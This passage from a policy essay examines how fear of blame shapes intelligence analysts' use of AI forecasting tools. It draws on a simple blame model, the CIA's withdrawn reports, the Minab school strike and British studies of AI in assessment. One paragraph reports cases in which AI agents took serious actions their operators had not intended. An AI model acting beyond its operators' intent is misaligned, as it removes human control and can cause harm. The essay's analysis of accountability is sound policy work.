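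Other experiments had mixed results that depended on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found in three studies that process accountability improved simple judgments but not complex ones. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) found that making people justify their process did not change their accuracy.

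*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments, found no significant overall difference between the two kinds of accountability. Outcome accountability was better by about half a standard deviation on complex tasks, and process accountability was better by about one standard deviation on simple tasks. These averages are shaky because only three of the nine tasks counted as simple, results varied enormously within each group, and the paper lists exactly the same numbers of participants for one small simulation as for Chang's tournament, which looks like a copying error.

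Still, the pattern suggests dividing the work by complexity. Checking whether a draft describes its sources is a fairly simple task that suits process rules, and software can do much of it. Forecasting whether a government will fall is complex, and the experiments give some support to judging analysts on their results for such tasks. The agencies mostly use process rules for both. Tetlock and Mellers observe that the agencies could easily test this choice, because they have years of managers' ratings of how well analysts followed the standards and could compare those ratings with the analysts' accuracy.

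The weakness of process rules matters more with AI, because if good process includes consulting the approved tool, an analyst can follow the rules without asking whether the tool is right.

### When does a frightened analyst warn?

A simple model shows how blame turns a probability into a warning. Suppose an analyst cares only about avoiding blame. Staying silent about an event that happens brings blame *M*, for a miss. Warning of an event that does not happen brings blame *F*, for a false alarm. If the analyst thinks the probability is *p*, silence has an expected cost of *pM* and warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Warning is cheaper when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

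*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a miss brings nine times as much blame as a false alarm (*M* = 9, *F* = 1), the analyst warns at any probability above 10%. If both bring equal blame, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm brings three times as much blame as a miss, the threshold is 75%. A scandal over a missed attack raises *M* and one over weapons that did not exist raises *F*, so the threshold moves even though the analyst's evidence and skill have not changed.

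Analysts do care about other things, including being right and protecting the country. The model isolates one motive to show what it does.

Analysts can also word a judgment vaguely. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that X's government falls at 30%, with *M* = 9 and *F* = 1. The expected blame is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for silence and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for a clear warning. A vague sentence like "we cannot rule out sudden change" might remove 80% of the blame for either error. The expected blame would then be 0.54 + 0.14 = 0.68, slightly less than for a clear warning, so the analyst writes the vague sentence.

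### An approved tool disagrees

Suppose the analyst in the same invented example has an AI tool approved by the agency and no longer has the vague option. The analyst still puts the probability at 30%, but the tool gives 5%. Suppose also that following the tool removes 80% of the blame for a mistake, because the analyst can point to the approved procedure, while contradicting it adds 50%, because everyone will ask why the analyst ignored it.

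| | Expected blame for silence | Expected blame for warning | What the analyst does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | 0.3 × 9 = 2.70 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 | Warns |
| Tool gives 5% | 2.70 × 0.2 = 0.54 | 0.70 × 1.5 = 1.05 | Stays silent |

The analyst still thinks there is a 30% chance that the government will fall, but the policymaker never hears that estimate. An observer would think she agrees with the machine and might attribute this to automation bias. Training her to be more skeptical of the tool would not help, because she is already skeptical.

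The same blame rules also work in the other direction. With these numbers, the analyst contradicts a reassuring tool only if she puts the probability of a collapse above about 45%. If the tool warns of a collapse, she repeats the warning unless she puts the probability below about 1.5%. Between those two figures, the tool's output determines whether she warns.

The result depends on invented percentages, and nobody has published measurements of how much blame an approved tool removes. A tool probably protects analysts more once an agency has endorsed it, written it into procedures and trained everyone to use it. A chatbot that an analyst tried on her own initiative would give her little protection.

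### The analyst answers for the tool's mistakes

An agency can also make analysts ignore a good tool. Suppose it tells them that they are fully responsible for anything they take from an AI system, and that managers treat an error copied from a machine as worse than an ordinary one. In another invented case, the analyst's own reading of the reports suggests an 8% chance that X's government will fall. The tool gives 40%, and she thinks it is fairly good, so she raises her estimate to 20%.

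If an AI tool persuades an analyst that an attack has a 20% chance of happening, and the blame is 9 for a miss (*M*) and 1 for a false alarm (*F*), her expected blame is 1.8 if she stays silent and 0.8 if she warns, so she ought to warn. But if a false alarm based on the tool's output brings three times the usual blame, her expected blame for warning rises to 2.4, and she stays silent even though the tool has changed her mind.

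Fear of blame also makes the analyst reluctant to accept reassurance from the tool. If trusting it and missing a collapse triples the blame, she will accept a low forecast only when she herself puts the chance of a collapse below about 4%. To others, this looks like stubbornness or algorithm aversion, but she would happily use the tool if the agency shared the blame for its errors.

Agencies may push analysts in both directions at once. The CIA's leaders encourage officers to use AI but also insist that humans remain responsible. Analysts have to guess which message will matter after a failure, and past failures are their best evidence.

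### Nineteen withdrawn reports

On February 20, 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, had picked them out of hundreds of finished reports from the previous decade. An internal review led by Ratcliffe's deputy, Ellis, agreed with the panel. The CIA said the products did not meet tradecraft standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration."

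The CIA published three of them in redacted form. One from 2015 concerned pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa. One from 2020 argued that contraceptive shortages during the pandemic threatened economic development. The third, from 2021, described how women were helping white extremist movements radicalize and recruit people.

Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision. He said he had been sending such reports back to the CIA for years with the observation that "they contain no intelligence" (CNN, 2026). Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected. In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), he describes the panel's members as political appointees and argues that intelligence professionals should make such judgments.

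Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who used to review the President's Daily Brief, read the three published reports. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, he concludes that they contain clear judgments, cite their sources, and do not recommend policies. He says they covered subjects policymakers were asking about at the time. He expects analysts to respond by hedging, narrowing what they say with confidence, and avoiding judgments likely to cause trouble.

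Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because they can read only three of the 19 reports and the CIA's announcement does not identify which passages broke the rules. O'Neill makes the more detailed case, but he is a critic of the administration and his prediction about analysts is unconfirmed. Curlee, also a critic, proposes a reform that both sides could accept in principle. Congress would require a written rationale for any recall, notice to the intelligence committees and the preservation of dissents.

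Ratcliffe accused the analysts of breaking process standards, up to eleven years after they wrote, rather than of being wrong about the world. This matters in the blame model because an accurate forecast would have been no defense. Following their managers would not have protected the analysts either, since managers had cleared all 19.

An analyst who fears the same treatment might run a draft through an AI tool that checks it against the tradecraft standards, and keep the result. That would be reasonable but might not work, because a tool that approved a paper in 2021 would have applied the standards as people understood them then, and a panel in 2026 could still object. It is easier for analysts to write about something else, and an AI tool that flags trends cannot help if they have learned which trends to avoid.

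### An unwelcome answer on Venezuela

The 2025 dismissals at the National Intelligence Council followed a single judgment, on whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. The question came from Stephen Miller, the president's homeland security adviser, and Curlee says she sent it to the Council as an official on the National Security Council staff. She says its wording nearly matched the conditions in the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that allows a president to detain and deport citizens of a hostile country.

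The Council answered no, which weakened the administration's position in court. Gabbard denounced the finding and in May 2025 fired two senior analysts over it, including the acting chair who had stood by it. Curlee adds that, before the war with Iran, the administration fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency over damage assessments that contradicted the president.

Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) quotes Trump's promise to "clean out all of the corrupt actors" in the security agencies. Tim Weiner, who has covered those agencies for decades, says there that Trump is wrecking the country's national security. Curlee's account of the Venezuela assessment gives no sign that anyone showed the evidence behind its finding to be faulty, and she was in a position to know how the question arose. Firing the people who wrote the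 assessment might look like ordinary discipline if politics had shaped their work.

This kind of blame requires another term in the model, *U*, the punishment for an unwelcome judgment, whether it proves right or wrong. Suppose X's leader is a friend of the president, so any warning about him is unwelcome. The expected punishment for warning is now (1 − *p*)*F* + *U*. With *M* = 9 and *F* = 1, the analyst warns only when *p* is above (1 + *U*)/10.

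| Punishment for an unwelcome warning (*U*) | Probability at which the analyst warns |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 6 | 70% |
| 9 or more | Never |

A machine could help such an analyst either stay silent or report bad news. A low forecast from an approved tool would justify the silence she already prefers. A high one might let her present bad news as the system's result instead of her own opinion, which could protect her from accusations of disloyalty to the president. But an official willing to fire analysts could also replace the people who chose the software and wrote its instructions. There is no public evidence that AI played a part in the Venezuela assessment or in the 19 withdrawn reports.

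### The school in Minab

The clearest recent example of people asking whether AI caused a deadly mistake comes from military targeting. On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. Just Security reports that at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents died, and other counts are higher.

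Suspicion fell on AI because the campaign relied on it. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that, according to officials, the Maven Smart System, which combines data for military planners, identified priority targets and helped choose weapons. Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model. The Next Web (2026) reports that 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although planners had presumably prepared many of them in advance.

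A preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from outdated intelligence. Futurism, citing *The New York Times*, reports that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The inquiry was also examining whether AI models or other data programs were at fault.

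Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who blamed people working from old information. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer who did not compare new pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

By early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the investigation's findings (Associated Press, 2026). An official told the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said only that the investigation was continuing, and Central Command had declined to say whether AI had a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

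Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not know how the military had used its model, but he believed the military had kept to the principle that "a human makes the final decision." Like the CIA leaders' similar promises, that principle does not specify whether the human is the officer who approved the strike, the one who prepared the coordinates, or whoever failed to update the record. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for accountability, with prosecutions where appropriate. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* asks whether commanders can be criminally responsible even for a mistaken strike.

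This does not prove that officials used AI to escape blame, since investigations of this kind can take a long time for good reasons. The error also concerned a building, not a forecast. But analysts who supply data to such systems will have followed the case, and some could conclude that relying on the system is safe because nobody answers for a mistake when many people and programs contribute to it. Others could conclude that it is dangerous, since officials who do explain a failure blame the humans who used the system.

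Neither lesson gives much reason to recheck a target already in the database, which might have saved the children in Minab. A reviewer who holds up a target in the first hours of a war delays the operation and contradicts an official record. If the reviewer is wrong, the harm is obvious to everyone, but if the reviewer is right, nobody knows that a school was spared.

### Would scoring forecasts help?

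Tetlock and Mellers propose replacing arguments about blame with a record of scored forecasts. Analysts would state probabilities for well-defined events, and the agency would score them over many questions. The two expect this to show the agency which people, training and methods are accurate. They also expect it to separate judgments of fact, which are the analyst's job, from judgments about which mistakes are worse, which belong to elected officials.

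In the invented example, the analyst would report only her 30% estimate. A policymaker who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would act on it, and one who considers them equal would not. The analyst would no longer have to guess *M* and *F*. She would also have a reason not to copy the tool, since reporting 5% when she believes 30% would worsen her expected Brier score. Recording both her number and the tool's would eventually show which deserved more weight.

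The usual objection is that analysts would hedge or avoid hard questions. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* quotes a similar conclusion from Moynihan and Nielsen, two scholars of public administration, that officials learn from published performance data to avoid low scores instead of aiming for high performance. Several of the 25 people interviewed about crowd forecasting also mentioned fear of leaving a record of mistakes.

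Scoring forecasts can make analysts hedge, depending on how managers use the scores. If managers look only at averages over many questions, an analyst does best by being honest. But suppose a manager demands an explanation for every forecast that scores worse than 0.5. An analyst who is 90% sure and says so has a 10% chance of scoring 0.81 and having to explain it. If she says 70%, her worst possible score is 0.49. She would never have to explain a forecast between 30% and 70%, so the rule would push analysts toward the middle of the scale.

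A separate problem is that analysts may avoid hard questions, because someone who forecasts only very unlikely events will have a better average score than an equally good colleague who forecasts events with roughly even odds. Managers can address this by assigning the questions and comparing analysts only on questions they have both answered. Comparing analysts with the AI tool on the same questions would also correct for difficulty, but anyone who copied the tool could never score worse than it. This is another reason to have analysts record their own forecasts before they see the tool's.

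Luck is harder to remove from an individual analyst's scores. Suppose an analyst's scores are truly better than the tool's by 0.02 on average, but the gap on a single question typically varies by about 0.2. Showing the difference with the usual 95% confidence would take nearly 400 questions, or 16 years for an analyst who makes two scorable forecasts a month. Judging analysts by their individual scores would therefore reward and punish them mostly for chance, which is the trouble with the present system. Tools, training courses and large offices accumulate scored forecasts much faster.

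Two practitioners, Lowenthal and Marks (2015), are skeptical in *Is U.S. Intelligence Analysis as Good as It Gets?* of what they see as an endless American pursuit of perfection. Tetlock and Mellers don't promise perfection, but they argue that intelligence failures cost so many billions that even a small improvement would pay for the record-keeping.

Politicians may not want it either. An official who has to state how many false alarms are worth one missed radiological attack will be tempted to say that no miss is acceptable, which would mean accepting any number of false alarms. The agencies would also risk embarrassment if they revealed their errors or scored worse than a prediction market. Tetlock and Mellers concede that a prudent director might refuse for these reasons, and that escaping the blame game would take leaders willing to risk their reputations.

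Scoring would not have protected the Council's acting chair either, if Curlee is right that the offense was giving an unwelcome answer. Tetlock and Mellers suggest another method for such disputes, in which each side states in advance what it expects and what evidence would change its mind. A White House official who thought Venezuela was directing the gang would have had to name the evidence that should exist if that were true. Tetlock and Mellers also describe a grim scenario in which politicians use intelligence as a tool while in power and as a target when out of it, and have no interest in such tests.

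Scoring might at least have changed the argument over the withdrawn reports. A claim that contraceptive shortages "threaten" development cannot be right or wrong, so critics and defenders could argue only about the authors' motives. If the report had given a probability that births in certain countries would rise by a stated amount by 2022, anyone could now compare that forecast with the actual births.

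An agency that wants to start scoring forecasts could score its AI tools before its analysts. No analyst's career depends on a tool's Brier score, and the agency needs that score to decide how much following the tool should protect someone from blame. The official who bought the tool may be less willing to have it scored, because a poor score would reflect badly on the purchase.

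## What do policymakers do with a machine's forecast?

Officials could set aside an AI tool's forecasts even after their agency had scored the tool for years and found it accurate. Whether an official uses a forecast depends partly on when it arrives, whether it bears on a choice the official has to make, what reasons come with it, and who delivers it. The evidence comes from interviews and experiments with invented cases, since outsiders rarely see an official receive a real forecast and decide what to do with it.

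### What makes a forecast usable

In the Statecraft interview, Johnston prefers two to three weeks' notice of a crisis. Ten years is too early because policymakers are thinking about the next election, and one day is too late for them to act.

The time frame also changes how a forecast reads. Suppose an AI tool gives country X's government a 70% chance of falling within six months, and the risk is the same every week. The chance that it falls in the next three weeks is then about 13% (1 − 0.3^(3/26)). In the official American vocabulary, the six-month forecast is "likely" and the three-week forecast is "very unlikely." An official who reads only the three-week forecast may do nothing. But if governments like X's fall in 5% of six-month periods, 13% is about 22 times the usual three-week risk. A tool could easily show both forecasts and the comparison with the usual risk.

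Many questions are also too vague to answer. Johnston's example is "Whither China?", which he calls almost meaningless and blames on poor tasking. He wants officials to ask for three ways events in a country could develop over the next three weeks, and the signs that would show which is happening. One sign might be colonels moving their families abroad. An official with that list can prepare a response to each possibility.

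A good answer also requires knowing what the question is for. The UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* expects analysts to understand the decision their customer has to make. An analyst can phone the customer's staff to ask about that decision, but a forecasting tool has only the typed question unless the customer adds the context.

Officials want reasons as well as a number. One of the 25 people whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed about crowd forecasts said people tend to discount a forecast when they don't get the methodology. Most interviewees wanted reports to explain the method behind a forecast, and several wanted them to say who the forecasters were. Only one of those quoted asked for the track record, which is the best guide to how much weight the number deserves. An AI system can describe its method in seconds but needs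 months or years to build a track record.

The messenger matters because officials have other sources they trust. Johnston's example of the best consumer of intelligence is Colin Powell, who wanted analysts to tell him separately what they knew, what they didn't know and what they thought. Johnston complains that other generals and ambassadors have lunch with a foreign counterpart and decide they understand that person better than anyone else does, often without considering that the counterpart may be lying. If X's defense minister assures an ambassador over lunch that the army is loyal, the ambassador may well give that more weight than a machine's 70%.

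### How senior British officials reacted to AI

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation writes assessments for the prime minister and other senior officials. It and GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, commissioned CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research center, to study how analysts should tell these readers about AI's part in an assessment. The resulting paper is Hughes, Carter and colleagues' *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (2024).

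The research ran from June 2023 to January 2024. Thirty analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. Then 16 senior officials from several departments worked through an invented election security crisis, in which some of the intelligence came from a fictitious but plausible machine learning classifier.

The senior officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a system nobody could interpret, and they asked for confirmation from sources people could check. They trusted AI more to spot an event than to work out its cause. They would have used its findings to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for a high-stakes decision.

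Participants' technical knowledge varied widely. A minority wanted to know how the system had been trained, how it had been tested, and where it had been used before. Those with technical expertise led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant said they knew "so little about AI" that making a decision felt impossible. Participants wanted a technical expert in the room and briefings beforehand, and several wanted a formal scheme to approve models.

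Most of the people interviewed earlier had expected readers to need much less. They thought a finished assessment usually had to say only that AI had been used, because the analyst is responsible for checking error rates and allowing for them. One said that if a report requires any skill or interpretation from its reader, "it has gone wrong." The two groups may have disagreed partly because the exercise put the AI system at the center of a crisis, where anyone would question it.

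Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information in stages. The analyst summarizes measures such as error rates as the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, then combines those into one rating, which helps determine the wording of the assessment. Readers with more expertise could ask for a technical annex. This would spare most officials the detail, but a single rating could hide important differences between tools. A tool that is accurate about elections and poor at predicting coups might get the same rating as one that is mediocre at both.

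Hughes and colleagues warn that disclosing detailed information about a tool could also lead officials to give it more weight and discard other sources.

The study is now an early baseline. It did not test forecasts or chatbots, and its small exercise took place when few officials had much experience with generative AI. The researchers expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar, but no public study has repeated the exercise to check.

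### What Britain has changed since

When the study came out in April 2024, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised that the government would "carefully consider" it, according to the UK government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. One of the study's main recommendations was that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets Britain's analytic standards, issue guidance on how to describe AI's uncertainties and when to tell readers that AI was used.

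The common standards PHIA (2025) published the following March do not mention AI. PHIA tells analysts to record any methods or techniques they use, and says analysts "may make reference to them in the product." An analyst who relied on an AI forecast should therefore leave a record of it, but could follow the rule without telling the official who reads the assessment. PHIA may have issued more specific guidance inside government.

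Britain has also kept words in place of numbers. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says percentages could make judgments look too precise, since most are not based on quantitative data. The British scale leaves gaps between its terms, with "likely" covering about 55% to 75% and "highly likely" about 80% to 90%. An AI forecast of 78% is "likely" on the American scale but falls in the gap between these two British terms, so a British analyst would have to round it.

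British assessments also carry a rating of analytical confidence, which reflects how good the evidence is and how easily the judgment might change. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) points out that analysts and officials often struggle to define the term. An AI tool could make it more concrete by repeating its forecast without its most important source. If the 70% for X drops to 45% without the reports from the spy in the interior ministry, the official learns that the forecast depends heavily on one person.

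Outside intelligence, British officials have had more chances to get used to AI. The government's communications service built Assist, which Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025) calls the first general-purpose AI tool approved for use across government. A trial with 20,000 civil servants suggested that AI could save each of them nearly two weeks a year, according to a summary by APO, an online policy library. The trial concerned office work, so it provides little evidence of whether a minister would trust a forecast.

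Officials have also heard more about AI going wrong. In September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament about several cases that summer in which AI agents took serious actions their operators had not intended (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Some of the cases came from the government's own AI Security Institute. Hughes and colleagues had warned that officials might reject one system's output because a different system had recently failed in public. A busy minister may not distinguish a tool that reads reports and returns a probability from an agent left to work alone for days.

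It is hard to say how much AI British intelligence now uses. Privacy International's *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that the agencies are probably using it for tasks such as summarizing and translation, but the campaign group had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries.

### How officials handle probabilities

The British worry about false precision has a long history, but so does the complaint that words are too vague. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) mentions General Gray, who was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures in the Joint Chiefs' assessment of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. He thought the misreading of their word "fair" was one of the project's key misunderstandings.

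Critics of expressing likelihood as a percentage say it creates an illusion of rigor, so that officials take more risks or stop looking for information too soon. In line with this view, a 2015 Defense Intelligence Agency memo told analysts that the agency "does not condone" the practice. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested the critics' argument with Lerner and Zeckhauser in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), using survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 members of the public.

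Contrary to the critics' claims, people who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support a proposed action than people who read them in words, and more open to gathering further information. The critics had more support when participants estimated probabilities themselves, because using numbers made their overconfidence worse, particularly among the least accurate.

An official who reads a machine's 70% forecast is in the first situation, which is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts. But the numbers in these experiments did not come from a machine, and the illusion of rigor could return if officials think a computer's figure is more scientific than an analyst's.

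A much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), measured how well officials estimate probabilities. Friedman surveyed students, mostly senior officers and civilian officials, at four military education programs in Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. The 1,894 participants came from more than 40 countries and made 63,130 judgments. Each survey asked participants to estimate the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

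| Officials' estimate | How often the statement was true | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 57% | 33 points |
| 10% | 32% | 22 points |

The 90% estimates would have an average Brier score of about 0.35 (0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9²), worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Friedman calculates that 96% of the participants would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

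The gap is wider at 90% than at 10% because officials tend to believe false statements. An official who considers whether X's government will fall may therefore overestimate the chance that it falls, while a colleague who considers whether it will survive may overestimate the chance that it survives. Asking each official both questions would reveal the error if that official's two answers added up to more than 100%.

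These were quick answers to survey questions, and officials would spend more time on a real decision. Friedman argues that first impressions still matter because they influence later thinking and officials often have to decide in a hurry. Whether participants answered in numbers or in official terms such as "likely" made no real difference in this study, which is in tension with the 2017 finding that numbers made overconfidence worse.

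Friedman contrasts his results with an earlier study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts of the Middle East were underconfident. The two studies used very different tasks, but together they suggest that underconfident analysts may be writing for officials who are far too confident.

This affects how an official should combine her own view with a machine's. Suppose she is 90% sure that X's government will survive, and the tool gives it a 30% chance. Averaging the two in log odds, as in the crowd forecasting example, gives 66%. But if her 90% judgments come true only 57% of the time, she should first lower her own figure to 57%. The average is then 43%, so she would expect the government to fall. If she knows X much better than the participants knew the survey topics, she should make a smaller correction. Very few officials have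 the scored record of past judgments needed to work out its size.

### When officials ask the machine themselves

Officials can get an AI forecast without going through an agency. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the leader of a foresight team in Britain's Cabinet Office cites a news story suggesting that ChatGPT had designed US tariffs and another finding that a British minister had used AI for policy advice. The writer thought senior leaders around the world were probably experimenting with AI too. The tariff story was only a suggestion, and neither story concerned intelligence. There seems to be no confirmed public case from 2025 or 2026 of an official making a national security decision because of a chatbot's probability.

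The main attraction is speed. If the useful window is two to three weeks, an assessment that takes a week to write and clear uses up a third to a half of it. An official who asks a tool directly gets an answer before a meeting and can ask a follow-up during it.

The official also loses the person who would have asked whether the question was the right one. Fingar, the former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, checked what a senior director really wanted to know about Iraq before the Council answered. Hughes and colleagues list badly framed questions as a risk even for trained analysts, who may get irrelevant answers and not notice unless their knowledge of the subject exceeds the model's. Officials usually know less about the subject than analysts do.

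Officials can also get the answer they want by rewording the question. Suppose a tool's estimates of the chance that X's government falls average 60% across different wordings, with a standard deviation of eight points. An official who asks ten versions and keeps the lowest answer will end up, on average, with about 48%. In the U.S. intelligence vocabulary, that changes the judgment from "likely" to "roughly even chance." An official can get much the same result unintentionally by rephrasing the question whenever the answer looks wrong and stopping when it looks right. Analysts under political pressure can refuse to change a judgment, and their colleagues will know that someone asked them to, but nobody else may know that an official asked a chatbot nine other versions of a question.

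A tool could guard against this by running each question in several wordings, including the opposite one, and showing the range of answers. It could also record every version of the question. Officials might object, since a log of their questions would show an intelligence agency what the White House was considering.

Direct use by policymakers would also be awkward for the agencies. Johnston criticizes officials such as Henry Kissinger and Donald Rumsfeld for assuming they were the smartest people in the room and asking for raw data to interpret themselves. He has "not seen a terribly successful model of that." An AI system that summarizes raw reports would make this way of working much easier, and the summary might leave out the warning that a source has lied before.

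Research outside intelligence points to another risk for the agencies. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty*, experts who showed machine-made projections directly to the people they advised undermined their own authority, because the future looked so certain that their audience no longer saw a need for experts. Those who used the projections selectively, keeping some uncertainty visible, kept their role.

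Although an intelligence agency could take this as a reason to keep its forecasting tool from officials, it would be better to let them query it. Withholding the tool would protect the analysts' position, but an official in a hurry could still ask a commercial chatbot, which has none of the agency's secret reports. The agency's tool should show the analyst's separate estimate beside its own, so that officials get a quick answer and can see where the two disagree. Hughes and colleagues warn that an early AI report of an imminent attack could stick in an official's mind even after human analysts conclude that the danger is lower, so the order in which officials see the estimates matters.

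### Is a senior champion enough?

Many of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought a single senior sponsor could create demand for forecasts. One said that a bureaucracy will do almost anything once a senior official champions it. Another thought that putting a few crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief would make other offices want the same attention for theirs. A third believed that a few stories of forecasts that changed a senior official's decision would do more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

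A sponsor can put a forecast in front of an official but may not be able to make it useful. The interviewee who strongly believed in senior champions also called crowd forecasts "interesting, but not immediately relevant," the kind of thing a policymaker means to read but doesn't get to. Samotin and colleagues also cite research suggesting that emotions and values shape how decision-makers respond to risk more than numerical information does. If so, a probability does not address officials' main concerns.

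Friedman's experiments count against the strongest version of that view, because officials changed their choices when they saw numbers. However, the experiments gave participants a probability and asked them to decide, whereas a real official can ignore a forecast. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* describes senior members of the George W. Bush administration as having put little systematic effort into assessing the long-term risks of invading Iraq. They assumed that the military could easily stabilize the country. A forecast of those risks would have been relevant, but they did not seek one.

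Britain offers some evidence on what champions can achieve. The chair of its Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ both signed the foreword to the 2024 study, welcoming AI in analysis. Eleven months later, the public analytic standards did not mention AI and still called for words instead of percentages. But those leaders supported AI in general and had not asked to see machine forecasts in their own papers. The CIA's leaders have done the same in the United States.

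A champion would probably have more success by asking for forecasts about choices. Friedman and colleagues give the example of General Stanley McChrystal, who in 2009 recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because it offered "the best prospect for success." President Obama could not judge from that whether the improvement was worth the cost. If success would be worth five times what the plan costs, the plan is justified only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. Raising it from 10% to 20% would not be enough, while raising it from 40% to 70% would, though either could be the best prospect available.

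So the official needs two forecasts, one with the plan and one without it. An AI tool can supply both in minutes, though only one can ever be checked against what happens. Comparing them gives an estimate of the plan's effect, which partly answers the objection that probabilities do not fit real decisions. Friedman argues in *War and Chance* that such estimates are sometimes logically necessary for a sound choice, even when they are subjective.

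It also makes the forecasts more threatening. A number showing that a plan adds only ten points is an argument against the plan, and the 2017 experiments suggest that officials who see numbers become less willing to act. A sponsor may therefore stop asking for forecasts, or ask only for the favorable ones. Sponsors also leave office, so a standing rule that every proposal for military action must include both forecasts would be more durable than one sponsor's support, although officials could still choose how to define success.

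## When is the origin of a judgment hidden?

An official can ask an AI the same question in ten different wordings, keep one answer, and tell a meeting that "the AI puts it at 48%." Everyone in the room will take this for the AI's finding, although the official picked it. An analyst can also sign an AI's forecast as her own. In both cases, the people who rely on the judgment don't know where it came from, so they may give it the wrong weight.

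A judgment with a hidden origin may still be right, but it is harder to correct if it is wrong. Suppose engineers discover in May that a model has been misreading country X's state media since January. If analysts recorded when they used the model, the agency can recheck those assessments, as it would after learning that a human source was a fabricator. Without a record, it can't tell which assessments relied on the model, so it has to recheck all of them or none.

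Few cases inside intelligence agencies are publicly documented. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, note that agencies keep most of their uses of AI secret, so researchers must rely on public information. There seems to be no confirmed public case of an analyst passing off an AI forecast as her own. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, because successful concealment leaves no case to document. The best evidence comes from police forces, where researchers watched people handle predictions, and from experiments in other kinds of work.

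### The machine's draft becomes the analyst's judgment

Suppose an analyst has an hour to answer a question and keeps the word "likely" from a sentence that the agency's AI tool drafted. Her manager wants a sharper opening. She changes a phrase about the army after an analyst at the State Department objects to it. Several people have now worked on the assessment, but only she knows that "likely" came from the tool.

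The reviewers have reasons not to ask where a judgment came from. The manager trusts the analyst's knowledge of X, and the State Department trusts the CIA to have done its own analysis. The official who reads the result assumes it is based on years of expertise.

Even without AI tools, readers of finished intelligence seldom learn which analyst chose the word "likely," because "we" stands for the whole agency. But the agency vouches for that analyst, having hired her, trained her and reviewed her earlier work. It could vouch for a tool in a similar way if it had scored the tool's forecasts on comparable questions. Until it has, using "we judge" for the tool's conclusions implies that the agency knows more about their reliability than it does.

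Using AI is not always laundering. A tool that fixes spelling, for example, doesn't change the judgment. The test is whether the judgment would have been different without the tool, and the analyst may not know. If she wrote down an estimate of 50% before opening the tool, she can see that it moved her to "likely." If she wrote down nothing, she may believe she thought so all along, and then she will not disclose the tool's influence even if she is honest.

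### A preference presented as the machine's finding

People can get a particular answer by switching models or rerunning the question, as well as by rewording it. One model may give lower probabilities than another for almost every country, and the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

Suppose an AI model, when asked a neutrally worded question about X, gives a probability below 45% in one run out of five, which the official vocabulary calls "unlikely." Someone who runs the question ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The briefing slide then reads "AI forecast: 42%," which is accurate but omits the other nine runs. To prevent this, the agency could fix the model and the number of runs in advance and report the median result.

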